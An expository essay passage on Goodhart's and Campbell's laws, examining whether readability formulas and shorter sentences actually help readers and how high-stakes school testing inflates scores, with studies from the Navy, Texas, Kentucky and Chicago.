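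This can happen without any cheating or loss of learning. Suppose ten students score between 40 and 85, then all study hard for the next exam and score between 80 and 85. They may all have learned more, but the marks are now much less useful for telling who is best. Readability grades could lose their usefulness in the same way. If every contractor honestly rewrote its manuals to score exactly tenth grade, the sailors would benefit, but an editor could no longer use the grade to choose the easiest manual.

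### How the versions differ

| Version | What fails | Does anyone have to intend it? | How certain is failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, 1976 | The indicator and the activity it monitors | No, but his examples are mostly deliberate | More likely the more people use the indicator |
| Goodhart, 1975 | A statistical relation | No | A tendency |
| Lucas, 1976 | Forecasts based on behaviour under an old policy | No, people only have to adapt | Avoidable if forecasts include people's reactions |
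| Hoskin, 1996 | The measure | No | Certain |
| Strathern, 1997 | The measure, including its power to separate performances | No | Certain in the famous sentence, gradual in the next |

The most important distinction is between a measure that stops working and an activity that gets worse. If writers add full stops where they make no difference to the reader, the grade loses its meaning and the Navy could look for another measure, but the manuals are as good as before. If writers also break up conditions and exceptions to get a better grade, sailors get worse instructions than they would have without the rule. Only Campbell's version states both dangers. Goodhart's sentence covers only the first, so people who cite it as proof that targets damage schools or hospitals are making Campbell's claim.

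None of the versions requires dishonesty. Campbell's phrase "corruption pressures" suggests it, and many of his examples involve it, but he also cites an employment office that rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help, and some may have thought this was what the office wanted.

Campbell knew of measures that had survived political pressure, which counts against the absolute wordings of Hoskin and Strathern. In 1969 he noted that the American indices of unemployment and the cost of living, though imperfect, had embarrassed the governments that published them. He later suggested studying how such measures resisted distortion. Strathern's remark about examinations describes a matter of degree, and is more defensible than the absolute statement she makes just before it.

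### Who was first

Jeffery Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell has priority because versions of his law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that this is arguable, and *Building less-flawed metrics* describes the two men as noticing the problem independently, Campbell first. The 1969 article supports Rodamar on the idea, since it already describes indicators becoming goals and officials altering records. But the law in its familiar form did not appear until a year after Goodhart's paper. Campbell developed his ideas in several papers in between. In one of them, *Methods for the Experimenting Society*, which dates from 1971 but was not published until 1988, he called it a truism that measurement itself changes things.

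Others had noticed the problem before either man. Campbell cited 1950s studies of Soviet production targets and a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, and Ojemann had warned about readability formulas even earlier.

Goodhart recalls his law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind the Lucas critique. He never expected anyone to use it regularly, let alone seriously, and thinks it caught on because it seemed simpler than Lucas's argument.

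## What shorter sentences did for readers

If long sentences are common in hard texts but do not make them hard, even an honest writer who shortens sentences to help readers may not make the text any easier to read. This would be the causal form of Goodhart's law, in which someone changes a proxy in a way that does not affect the goal.

Duffy and U'Ren report that in 1963 Klare knew of only six controlled studies that had varied the difficulty of words or sentences. One found an improvement, and it came from simpler vocabulary. In 1962, E. B. Coleman rewrote part of a psychology textbook so that its sentences averaged 38.6 words in one version and 15.4 in another. That gap equals about nine grades in the Flesch-Kincaid formula, but the difference in comprehension was only marginally significant.

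### Eight passages in four versions

Duffy and U'Ren designed their own study, published in 1982, to give simpler writing the best possible chance of helping readers. They took eight passages from the Nelson-Denny, a standard American reading test. Four tell a story and four explain something. The longest has about 600 words and the others about 200 each, and there are 36 multiple-choice questions in all.

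They wrote three new versions of each passage. For the first, they replaced every word that was not on lists of common words, unless they could find no suitable substitute. This changed about a quarter of the content words. The replaced words averaged 3.2 syllables and their substitutes 1.8. For the second version, they kept the vocabulary but turned every sentence into a simple one with no more than two phrases, which cut the average length from 21.3 words to 9.8. The third version had both simpler words and simpler sentences.

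This was more careful than scattering full stops. Duffy and U'Ren added or removed pronouns, articles and connectives to keep the passages flowing, because they wanted to imitate a writer who follows advice on clear writing and lets the score take care of itself. The score improved a great deal. The original passages averaged a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 11.5. Simpler words lowered it to 10.1, simpler sentences to 7.3, and the two together to 5.5. (Their summary gives 11.3, 9.6 and 7.7 for the first three, but the grades they list for the individual passages average to the figures used here.)

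One of the passages describes Spanish soldiers creeping out of a city at night after a battle. The original begins with a 16-word sentence about a cloudy night made darker by constant drizzle. The short-sentence version splits this into three sentences. The first describes the clouds, the second describes the rain and the darkness, and the third adds that the rain did not let up. In the version that also has simpler words, "drizzling" becomes "sprinkling" and "obscurity" becomes "darkness".

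Some of the splits change the rhythm and also make the meaning harder to follow. In the original, the soldiers imagine that they can see enemies in the side streets, ready to spring at them. In the short-sentence version, they imagine the enemy in one sentence, and the enemy looks ready to attack in the next, which isn't marked as part of the fantasy. The sentence after that clears up the confusion. At the end of the original, the soldiers might well congratulate themselves on having escaped an attack. The revision puts a full stop after "themselves" and mentions the escape separately, so the reader has to work out why they might congratulate themselves.

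### What the recruits understood

The readers were 1,169 male Navy recruits, most between 17 and 20 years old and about halfway through basic training. Each took another form of the Nelson-Denny test to measure his reading ability, then read passages in one of the four versions. Duffy and U'Ren ran four experiments with different recruits and different tasks, and a fifth that reanalysed results from two of them.

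| Experiment | Recruits | Task | Simpler words | Simpler sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | See the questions, read, then answer | 63.3 percent correct, against 60.0 | No significant effect |
| 2 | 571 | Answer against the clock with the passage in view | 30.7 percent correct, against 26.0, among weak readers | No significant effect, lowest scores of the four versions |
| 3 | 124 | Fill in every fifth word, with no time limit | No significant effect | No significant effect |
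| 4 | 244 | Read, then see the questions for the first time | 13 percent improvement among weak readers, almost none among strong ones | No significant effect |

The first experiment resembled looking something up in a manual. The recruits knew what to look for before they started reading, and they had enough time to read each passage once, slowly. With simpler words, they got about one more answer right out of 36. The weaker half of the recruits had a median reading level of grade 8.7, so simplifying both words and sentences took the passages from about three grades above their level to three grades below it. This half did slightly worse on that version than on the original.

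The recruits may have had enough time to puzzle out anything, so Duffy and U'Ren allowed little more than half as long in the second experiment. Half of the recruits answered none of the last ten questions. Simpler words again helped the weak readers a little, but short sentences did not. The analysis left out the strongest readers because random assignment had produced unequal groups among them.

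In the third experiment, average scores on the original and on the version with both simplifications differed by only 1.5 percentage points. The experiment used a cloze test, the kind that Kincaid and colleagues had used to fit the Flesch-Kincaid formula, so it was the most likely place for a lower grade level to mean better understanding.

In the fourth experiment, the recruits did not see the questions until they had finished reading, so they had to remember whatever might matter. This experiment produced the only gain large enough to be useful, among weak readers whose passages had simpler words but kept the original sentences. Weak readers whose passages also had shorter sentences gained less. An editor relying on the Flesch-Kincaid grade would have expected the reverse, since simpler words alone lowered it by less than a grade and a half and both changes together lowered it by six grades.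 Some of the gain from simpler words may have come from easier questions, because Duffy and U'Ren also simplified the words in the questions to match the passages.

For the fifth analysis, they used the first and fourth experiments to check whether recruits did better on passages with lower grades. Among the eight original passages, higher grades went with fewer right answers on average, with a correlation of −0.70 in the first experiment and −0.57 in the fourth. The correlation was stronger among the passages with both simplifications, at −0.77 and −0.84, but almost disappeared among those with only simpler words. Any correlation based on eight passages is rough, but the grade was a fair guide to which passage was easier in three of the four versions.

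An editor could usually have used the grade to choose well among these passages, but lowering the grade of all eight, as a contractor might, would have helped the recruits little. The grade's usefulness for choosing is also evidence that the questions could detect differences in difficulty. The grades of the simplified passages presumably still reflected something the rewriting had not changed, such as how unfamiliar the subject was.

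### How a full stop can remove a reason

These results suggest that shortening sentences does little good, and it can also do harm. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) describes a schoolbook passage about how trees recover from fires. The original said that a tree will heal its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". An adaptor ended the sentence at "wounds" and began another with "It will grow", which lowers the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 8.3 to 3.3. But the word "by" showed that the tree heals by growing bark, and a child reading the adapted version has to infer this. A child who doesn't may think that healing and growing bark are two separate things the tree does.

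The example comes from a 1980 study by Alice Davison and colleagues. Davison and Kantor (1982) then compared four texts for adults with adaptations for less skilled readers, and found that some changes, including splitting complex sentences into their clauses, had made the text harder to understand. The best adaptations came from people who worked as conscientious writers and did not try to make a text fit a formula. They based these findings on a close reading of the texts, and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

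Explanations suffer most from this kind of editing, because they depend on words like "because" and "therefore". Armbruster, Osborn and Davison, in *Readability Formulas May Be Dangerous to Your Textbooks*, imagine an author who has to explain to sixth-graders why the pores of a leaf close at night. To meet the required grade level, she writes that the light fades, photosynthesis slows, carbon dioxide builds up, the cells around the pores relax, and the pores close. Her sentences average about six words. She includes nearly all the steps in the right order, but they read like a list of events.

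Her second version has sentences about twice as long and includes "because", "thus" and "consequently". It adds that the leaf keeps producing carbon dioxide in the dark, which is why the gas builds up. This version is clearly the better explanation, though Armbruster and colleagues did not test it on children, and the extra fact may matter as much as the connectives. The author has to discard it because its grade is too high.

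A lost connective matters more when the reader can't easily replace it. A sailor can supply the "because" that the careful rewriting of the boiler instruction left out, but most sixth-graders don't know what carbon dioxide does to a leaf. Anderson and Davison give an example in which even an adult can't be sure of the connection: "I moved the switch. The lights went off." Either moving the switch put the lights out, or the lights failed and the speaker moved the switch to get them back on. Joining the two sentences with "because" would make it clear that the lights failed first.

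Several experiments support this account. Anderson and Davison cite work from the 1970s in which children understood sentences joined by a connective better than a series of short sentences without one. In 1980 Judith Irwin found the same for fifth-graders and college students when either event could have caused the other, as in the example of the lights. Irwin and Pulver later confirmed the result with fifth- and eighth-graders. Adding a conjunction made the sentences longer, but it helped weak readers as well as strong ones.

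Eileen Blau separated the effect of connectives from that of sentence length in a study of college students learning English as a second language. She wrote eighteen short passages in three versions, with the same vocabulary and content. The first version had short, simple sentences, the second had complex sentences with clues to how the ideas were related, and the third had complex sentences without those clues. The students understood the second version best. Since the second and third both had complex sentences, length alone can't explain the advantage. Blau then tested the passages on eighth-graders to see whether readability formulas were a better guide for younger readers, and found that they weren't.

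Nomoto (2023), in *The Fewer Splits are Better*, cites a 2014 study in which language learners read simplified texts faster and answered questions about them more accurately. But those texts also repeated more words from one sentence to the next and used a less varied vocabulary, so shorter sentences may not have caused the improvement. In a 1991 experiment that Nomoto also cites, researchers made texts longer by spelling out what the originals left unclear, and learners scored higher on the longer versions.

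### Which long sentences are hard

Some evidence does support Flesch's idea that long sentences strain the reader's memory, at least when they delay their main clause. Irwin and Pulver gave readers sentences that used the same words but put the "because" clause either first or last. Third- and fifth-graders found the sentences harder when the "because" clause came first, but older readers did not. According to Anderson and Davison, elderly adults also had more trouble paraphrasing sentences with a long clause before the main verb, probably because their working memory had declined.

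The boiler instruction begins with its main clause, so a sailor has little to keep in mind while reading the rest, and there is less reason to split it. If it began "Because escaping steam can cause very painful burns, unless the pressure gauge has fallen to zero", splitting it might have helped a young or tired reader. A formula that counts words per sentence gives both orders the same score.

Weak readers may also gain more than others from short sentences. Anderson and Davison mention preliminary results from a study of seventh-graders, in which long sentences made texts harder to understand only for the weakest third of the class. This partly supports the usual advice, but it conflicts with the Navy's results, where even weak readers did not gain significantly from short sentences.

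The most successful revisions in this literature were made without regard to length. In a 1979 study of instructions to jurors, Robert and Veda Charrow compared two ways of rewriting them. The first used shorter sentences and simpler words to improve the readability score, and people remembered the result no better than the original, and sometimes worse. The second brought out the important information and removed distractions. For example, one revision replaced an abstract 17-word definition of contributory negligence, which used the terms "essential factor" and "proximate cause", with a plain 17-word definition about a plaintiff who helped to cause his own injury. Revisions of this second kind had about the same readability scores as the originals, but people recalled and paraphrased them significantly better.

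Isabel Beck and colleagues had a similar success with two stories from school readers. They replaced unclear pronouns, explained unfamiliar ideas and clarified the connections between events. Both skilled and less skilled third-graders remembered more of the main points from the revised stories, even though these scored a grade harder than the originals. A school that insisted on the lower grade would have rejected the version its pupils understood better.

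### Klare's defence

George Klare, who had warned against writing to a formula, accepted that formulas only predict difficulty, but he still thought familiar words and simple sentences would help readers under the right conditions. In a 1976 review, summarised by Duffy and U'Ren, he explained results like the Navy's by arguing that simplification may make no difference when readers are highly motivated, already know the subject, or have more time than they need. He also thought a fair test had to simplify both words and sentences, and by enough to take a text from above the readers' level to below it. Most of the studies he reviewed that found no benefit violated at least one of these conditions.

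This is a reasonable defence. Someone who badly wants to understand a sentence will reread it, and someone who knows how a boiler works can supply a missing "because". An independent experiment from 1978 also supports the point about motivation. Simplifying a text helped people learn from it, but the benefit shrank or disappeared when the researchers motivated readers or told them to process the text more deeply.

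Duffy and U'Ren designed their study to satisfy Klare's conditions. The passages were on unfamiliar subjects, the recruits had little reason to care about them, the grades fell by six, and the second experiment put readers under severe time pressure. But no experiment combined time pressure with a test of memory. The fourth experiment, the only one with a substantial effect, allowed as much time as the first, which Duffy and U'Ren had suspected was too much. With less time, the weak readers might have gained more from the simpler version. A writer working to a strict rule might well produce sentences as choppy as the ones about the Spanish soldiers, even if no good writer would, and the Navy wanted to know whether it could rely on such rules.

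Other evidence is harder for Klare to explain. He co-authored a 1979 study that simplified technical material to four grades below its readers' level, and comprehension did not improve. His review also only moderately supports the claim that formulas predict well. Bruce and colleagues report that 39 of the 65 studies Klare examined found that formula scores agreed with how readers performed. Among the studies that measured comprehension instead of reading speed, only half found agreement, and Klare himself noted that journals are more likely to publish positive results. In a 1957 study, 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were, and they tended to give the worst ratings to the sets that Flesch's formula scored as easiest.

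The defence is also awkward for the Navy, because a sailor repairing a pump usually wants to get it right and knows something about pumps. If simplification doesn't help such readers, it won't do much for the people who use technical manuals, even if it helps recruits in a classroom. In interviews that Duffy and U'Ren cite, 70 percent of the reading Navy personnel did at work was to find information for immediate use, as in the first experiment. Other features may matter more to these readers than simple prose. Janice Redish, comparing formulas with tests on typical readers, points out that formulas ignore content, layout, and aids to finding information.

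The best argument for short sentences may be that they keep people reading. None of Duffy and U'Ren's experiments could have detected this benefit, because the recruits had to keep reading, while people outside a test hall can stop. DuBay describes a study of 107 sets of instructions for car safety seats, which averaged a tenth-grade level, too hard for 80 percent of American adults. He says that people usually stop reading when a text exceeds their ability. If simpler instructions lead more parents to read to the end, they could do some good even though they don't improve the understanding of those who would have finished anyway.

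Duffy and U'Ren concede that simplification can help at the extremes, when many of the words are unfamiliar to readers, the sentences are very complex, and the task involves more than looking up a fact. An insurance policy like those Flesch scored at 10 out of 100 is probably such a case. A poor score is therefore still a useful warning, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) recommends using it as one. AHRQ's *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports* advises a writer whose text scores as too difficult for its audience to circle the long words and sentences and ask whether readers will understand them. It also advises circling short words that may be unfamiliar and short sentences with complicated grammar, which the formula will have missed.

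### Asking people which version is easier

More recent research has mostly asked people for their opinion of a text rather than testing whether they understood it. Nomoto studied whether splitting a sentence makes it more readable, and whether two pieces are better than three. He used 221 complex sentences, each with a two-sentence and a three-sentence version. BART, a language model, wrote some of the two-sentence versions, and people wrote all the other versions. Seven college-educated native English speakers judged each set.

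About two thirds of the judgements favoured the two-sentence version over the original, and just over 60 percent favoured the three-sentence version. Between two sentences and three, 58 percent preferred two and 40 percent preferred three. The raters also found the two-sentence versions more fluent, scoring them about 4.0 out of 5 against 3.7, and fluency predicted their preferences far better than anything else Nomoto measured. He suspects that further splitting disrupts the connections between ideas.

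This is evidence for moderate splitting, at least as a matter of taste. But Nomoto's printed examples are strings of facts joined by "and". One lists the clubs that a footballer plays for, and another gives the location, surface and length of a runway. They contain no reasons or conditions that splitting could remove. The boiler instruction contains a reason and a condition, so the result may not apply to it. Nomoto also did not test comprehension, and all of his raters were well educated, unlike the readers who are supposed to need shorter sentences most.

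In *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, Cardon and Doğruöz (2025) compared people's ratings of simplified texts with eight readability formulas, including both of Flesch's, and 1,066 other features of the texts' words, grammar and connections. They used 600 sentences, each rated by 15 people, and 500 paragraphs, each rated by three. Even the strongest correlations with the simplicity ratings were weak, at 0.22 for sentences and 0.30 for paragraphs, so the best single feature accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the sentence ratings and 9 percent in the paragraph ratings. None of the eight formulas was among the ten strongest measures of simplicity in either set.

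Some measures were better at predicting whether a simplified sentence kept the original's meaning. Sentences that had lost more words tended to be rated lower for preserving meaning, with a correlation of about 0.39 in absolute value. A program that shortens text by deleting words may therefore make it less faithful while hardly making it simpler.

One of Cardon and Doğruöz's results seems to contradict the experiments on connectives. Simplified sentences with more connectives got slightly lower ratings for simplicity, with a correlation of −0.17. That accounts for only 3 percent of the variation, and connectives tend to occur in longer and more complicated sentences, which may explain the lower ratings. The raters were also judging simplicity, while Blau's study tested comprehension. Someone who compares the two versions of the tree sentence may well call the split one simpler without noticing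 that it no longer explains how the tree heals. To find out whether a child has understood the explanation, a researcher would have to ask the child what the new bark is for.

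## School test scores under pressure

A child's answer about the new bark would tell a researcher more than a word count, but it would cover only one point in one passage. Every test also covers only part of a subject, yet people use the result to judge the whole. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2008) describes test scores as proxies for more comprehensive measures of achievement that are almost never available.

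American schools have had strong reasons to raise test scores. By the spring of 2002, nearly every state used the scores to hold its public schools accountable (Kane and Staiger, 2002, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*). California spent nearly $700 million on rewards in 2001, including bonuses of up to $25,000 for teachers in the schools whose scores rose most. The federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required every state to test children in grades three to eight and to intervene in schools that missed their targets.

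### What a test leaves out

Suppose a mathematics course covers 100 skills and the test asks about the same 40 every year. A student who knows 20 of the tested skills and 30 of the others scores 50 percent, and she also knows 50 percent of the course. Her teacher has time to teach her ten more skills. If the teacher spreads them evenly over the course, four will be on the test, and both her score and her knowledge rise to 60 percent. If the teacher chooses all ten from the tested skills, she scores 30 out of 40, or 75 percent, but she still knows only 60 percent of the course.

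She has learned the same amount either way, but the score exaggerates it. The teacher may also drop revision of untested skills to make time for the tested ones. If the student then forgets ten untested skills, she still scores 75 percent but knows no more of the course than when she started.

Score inflation is the gap between the rise in scores and any change in what the test was meant to measure. In the example, it is 15 points if she forgets nothing and 25 if she forgets ten skills. The score is 75 percent in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which one occurred.

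### Giving the old test again

A different test of the same subject can reveal score inflation, as long as nobody has prepared students for it. Students who know more mathematics should do better on both tests, though not by exactly the same amount, because no two tests cover quite the same skills.

In the late 1980s a physician, John Cannell, found that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to be above the national average. This is possible because publishers calculate the average from a sample of students who took the test years earlier, so every state can beat it if children are learning more. But researchers who followed up his work in 1990 found that the gains were partly spurious. Results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of students, did not show the same gains. NAEP produces no scores for individual students or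 schools, so teachers have little to gain from preparing a class for it.

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, ran a more direct check in a large, poor urban district that they agreed not to name. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar test from another series. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The results are in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is the average for the spring of third grade and each tenth is one month of school.

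In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in 1986. When the district switched to a new test in 1987, the published score fell to 3.7, then rose to 4.3 by 1990. But when students took the old test again in 1990, the median school scored only 3.83, about four months lower than in 1986. After an adjustment to put both tests on norms of about the same date, that score was 3.7, six months below the 1990 result on the new test. The median school had also scored 3.7 on the new test in its first year, so the district seems to have done about as well on an unfamiliar test in 1990 as it had three years earlier.

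Some schools had far larger gaps. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test, and one scored more than three years lower.

Students might have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave some of them a parallel form of the district's current test, with different questions of the same kind. This test didn't count either, but its results differed from the official ones by no more than a month. Students did worse only when the kind of test changed. They also scored seven months lower in mathematics on a test that covered the same content but included open-ended questions, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater difficulty by trying it out in two other districts.

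The evidence of inflated scores was weaker in reading. Scores on the old test had fallen by about four months since 1986, but in 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the current one. The official reading score had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain that could have been inflated.

### Kentucky and Texas

Kentucky introduced its own test in the early 1990s, and scores rose quickly. Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (Koretz and Barron, RAND, 1998) found that Kentucky's gains in mathematics on its own test were about four times its gains on the National Assessment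 of Educational Progress (NAEP).

Such ratios mean little unless both gains are on the same scale. States usually report the percentage of students who pass, and *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends* (Thiessen, Magda and Ho, 2008) warns that comparisons often depend on where each test sets its pass mark. Suppose scores follow a normal curve and students improve by 0.2 standard deviations on two tests. If one test's pass mark is at the old average, its pass rate rises from 50 to 57.9 percent. If the other's is 1.5 standard deviations below the old average, its pass rate rises only from 93.3 to 95.5 percent. The first gain looks more than three times as large, although neither test's scores are inflated.

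*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on NAEP, a national test, by dividing each change in the average score by the standard deviation. Texas students had to pass the state test to graduate, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. On the state test, they rose by 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. Across subjects and groups, gains on the state test were roughly two to six times those on NAEP.

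The two tests also showed different trends in the gap between white and black students. On the state test, the gap shrank substantially, and by 1998 it was about half the gap on NAEP, which had widened slightly. Part of the difference may have arisen because the state test was too easy. If strong students already answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't rise much further while others catch up. But an easy test also limits the average gain, so the test's easiness can't explain why the state's gains were so large.

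Klein and colleagues published their paper two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was running. Another team at RAND, led by David Grissmer, had just praised the state's NAEP results. The two teams asked different questions, though *RAND versus RAND*, in Education Next, treated their reports as in conflict. Grissmer's team found that Texas scored higher than other states after adjusting for students' backgrounds. Klein's team found that over four years Texas had improved faster than the nation in only one of three comparisons, fourth-grade mathematics. Both findings can be true, because a state can score well for its population without having improved much recently.

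Texas was not unusual. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement* (2007), the economist Brian Jacob compared state tests with NAEP and found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. He also examined the Texas results question by question. NAEP includes questions without answer choices and lets students use calculators and rulers on some others, but these features did not explain why scores on the state test rose faster than NAEP scores. Broader differences in skills and question formats explained the faster rise for fourth-graders, as one would expect if teachers had concentrated on what the state tested, but not for eighth-graders.

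### How a school can raise its score

Many teachers shift time towards the topics that a test covers, and Chicago's results show signs of this. From 1996 the city used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to decide which children could move up a grade and which schools to put on probation. Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, reports that the share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but only 4.3 on problem-solving. The test gives a lot of weight to number concepts and computation, which may also be easier to teach.

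A narrower method is to coach students on the form of the questions. If a state's geometry questions always use regular polygons, a teacher who notices this can leave out the irregular ones. Students can also gain marks by guessing on the Iowa test, which has no penalty for wrong answers. The share of Chicago eighth-graders who answered every mathematics question rose from 58 percent in 1994 to nearly 63 percent in 1998, but Jacob estimates that guessing explains only a small fraction of the city's gains. Coaching of this kind fits the causal form of Goodhart's law, because it raises the score without teaching much of the subject. A teacher can do it openly and think of it as helping the class.

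A school can also raise its average by changing who takes the test. If 20 students would average 60 points, but two of them who would score 30 stay home, the other 18 average 63.3. Many states have exempted students with learning disabilities or limited English, and some have set rules to stop schools from exploiting this. Kane and Staiger report that Massachusetts and Colorado counted absent students as failing, while Florida and Michigan denied their highest rankings to schools where too many students missed the test.

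Excluding students can affect scores on the comparison test as well. After Kentucky's fourth-grade reading scores rose on NAEP between 1994 and 1998, critics suggested that the state had left out more students with disabilities. A study commissioned by the federal education statistics office found that these exclusions had only a modest effect (Education Week, 1999). The rise was clearly significant even under the worst assumptions. In Chicago, Jacob found that more children entered special education after 1996, but this too could explain only a small part of the gains.

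### Catching altered answer sheets

Teachers can also give students the answers or change what students wrote afterwards. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for such cheating in the Chicago public schools by combining two signs of it.

One sign of cheating is a large jump in a class's scores that disappears the next year. When good teaching causes the jump, the children should keep much of what they learned. If someone corrected their answer sheets, the children knew less than their scores showed, so their gain the next year will be unusually small.

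The other sign is an unlikely pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same block of answers on many sheets. Children whose answers differ on most of the test will then share a run of identical ones, perhaps on hard questions that their class would normally get wrong.

Either sign can be innocent, since a class may have a lucky year or its children may give the same answers because they all learned the same topic. An honest class is much less likely to show both. Jacob and Levitt used the classrooms that showed both signs to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year. This is a minimum because the method can miss a teacher who changes a few answers on each sheet or gives the class extra time. When the city retested some classes under close supervision, scores fell in those the method had identified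 as likely cases of cheating.

Cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. Jacob and Levitt are particularly wary of rules with a sharp threshold, like the one in Chicago that put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its students reached the national norm in reading. A school at 14 percent could avoid probation by altering a few answer sheets, an incentive that a school at 40 percent didn't have.

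Still, cheating on this scale could not have produced most of Chicago's improvement. By 2000 the city's scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above their earlier trend in mathematics and 0.2 above it in reading. If 5 percent of classrooms had cheated enough to raise their scores by a full standard deviation, the city average would have risen by only 0.05 standard deviations.

### Why small schools win prizes

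Even if every teacher is honest, a ranking of schools will reward luck. The median American elementary school had 69 students per grade when Kane and Staiger wrote, so a few unusually able or disruptive children could change its average. For a school of that size, the margin of error on one year's score ran from about the 25th to the 75th percentile of similar schools.

The chance error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of students, so a school with four times as many students has about half the error. Small schools therefore tend to appear at both ends of a ranking. North Carolina gave awards each year to the 25 schools whose students' test scores had risen most. Over four years, 27.7 percent of the smallest tenth of elementary schools won at least once, and schools in that group were 23 times as likely to win as those in the largest tenth. The state also sent teams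 to help its worst-performing schools, and all but one of the elementary schools it chose were among the smallest 40 percent.

Kane and Staiger also worked out how much of the yearly change in a school's scores lasts. A lucky score this year raises the change from last year and lowers the change to next year. The correlation between successive changes is therefore −0.5 if scores vary only by chance, compared with 0 if every change is permanent. For fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina it was −0.37, which is 74 percent of the way from 0 to −0.5, so about 74 percent of the variation in yearly changes was temporary.

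| Measure of fourth-grade performance | Temporary share of variation, smallest fifth of schools | Temporary share, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 27 percent | 13 percent |
| Average gain by the same students over a year | 56 percent | 34 percent |
| Change in the school's average from one year to the next | Over 80 percent | Over 60 percent |

A state that switches from rewarding schools for high average scores to rewarding them for improvement may reward luck more often. Subtracting one year's average from another removes most of the stable differences between schools but keeps the chance errors from both years. Many people consider improvement the fairer measure because schools start with different students.

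This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and better statistics can reduce it. Kane and Staiger found that a carefully weighted average of several years' scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in later performance as a single year's score did. In most cases, a simple average achieved over half of that improvement. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of coaching, because a school can coach its students every year.

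### Stakes or security

Richard Phelps, a critic of this research who has worked in test development, accepts that score inflation is real and common, but in *Dan Koretz's Big Con* (2017) he blames it on poor security instead of high stakes. Nearly all the tests in Cannell's study had no formal consequences, yet their scores rose. Schools used the same questions year after year, teachers could study them beforehand, and administrators used the results to make themselves look good. Phelps contrasts this with Chile's university admission test, which matters a great deal to students. Outside staff supervise it, and the questions change completely every year. He says its scores have never shown inflation.

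In *Source of Lake Wobegon* (2010), Phelps objects that claims about high stakes rest heavily on a single 1991 study of an unnamed district, by Koretz and colleagues. He also says that the test in that study had no stakes. Koretz and colleagues said only that people perceived it as high-stakes, but the district did publish each school's results. Phelps is right that comparisons with NAEP can't separate the effect of stakes from that of security. Texas teachers gave the state test to their own students, while trained outsiders usually ran NAEP.

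Leaked questions can't easily explain the results. If teachers had drilled their classes on the exact questions, scores should have fallen on the parallel form of the test, but they barely changed. Students had apparently learned to handle that kind of test, and keeping the questions secret would not prevent this. Texas also used new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, which the state released, so teachers could prepare students for them without a leak.

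Chicago provides better evidence of how stakes affect scores. The city had given the Iowa test for years, but scores rose sharply only after it attached consequences to the results. Scores stayed roughly level in comparable cities without such a policy. The higher stakes clearly raised scores, but this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the rise was inflation.

The two explanations are also less opposed than Phelps suggests. Predictable questions make it possible to inflate a score, but people also need a reason to do it. By his own account, administrators had a reason even when the tests had no formal consequences, because they wanted to look successful. Public praise can put pressure on a measure even without formal rewards.

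Phelps also denies that most state tests test only a sample of a subject. He says their designers write at least one question for every standard in the curriculum, so the tests cover everything. But one question can't cover a whole standard. If the standard is adding two-digit numbers, there are 90 such numbers and 8,100 possible sums, which can appear in columns, in words or in a shopping problem. If the same form appears every year, a teacher can prepare students for that form and neglect the others.

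### Whether students learned more

Inflated scores can still contain real learning. Chicago students also took a state test with lower stakes, and over the whole decade they improved about as much on it as on the Iowa test. That could mean some of the Iowa gains were real. But the improvement on the state test began before 1996, at least in grades three and six, and did not speed up when the new policy began. This suggests the policy had little effect on what the state test measured. Jacob thinks neither reading is secure, because the tests differed in content and students may have put less effort into the state test, which no longer mattered.

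Jacob also questions how much it matters if gains fail to appear on another test. Koretz has written that better mastery of the tested sample "is of no interest" unless students have also improved in the wider subject. Jacob replies that a child who learns to add fractions has learned something useful even if the rest of her mathematics is no better. In the example of the 100 skills, the student who learns ten tested skills and forgets nothing does know more, but Koretz's objection applies to anyone who takes her score of 75 percent as a measure of the whole course. Both points seem right, but they answer different questions. A parent may care whether the child can add fractions, while a state that claims its schools have improved in mathematics needs evidence about the whole subject.

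In a 2011 study, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated how No Child Left Behind affected NAEP scores. Some states already had school accountability before the law, so it changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared how scores moved in those states and in states where accountability was new. They estimated that by 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.23 standard deviations. They also found some improvement in eighth-grade mathematics, mainly among weaker students, but none in fourth-grade reading.

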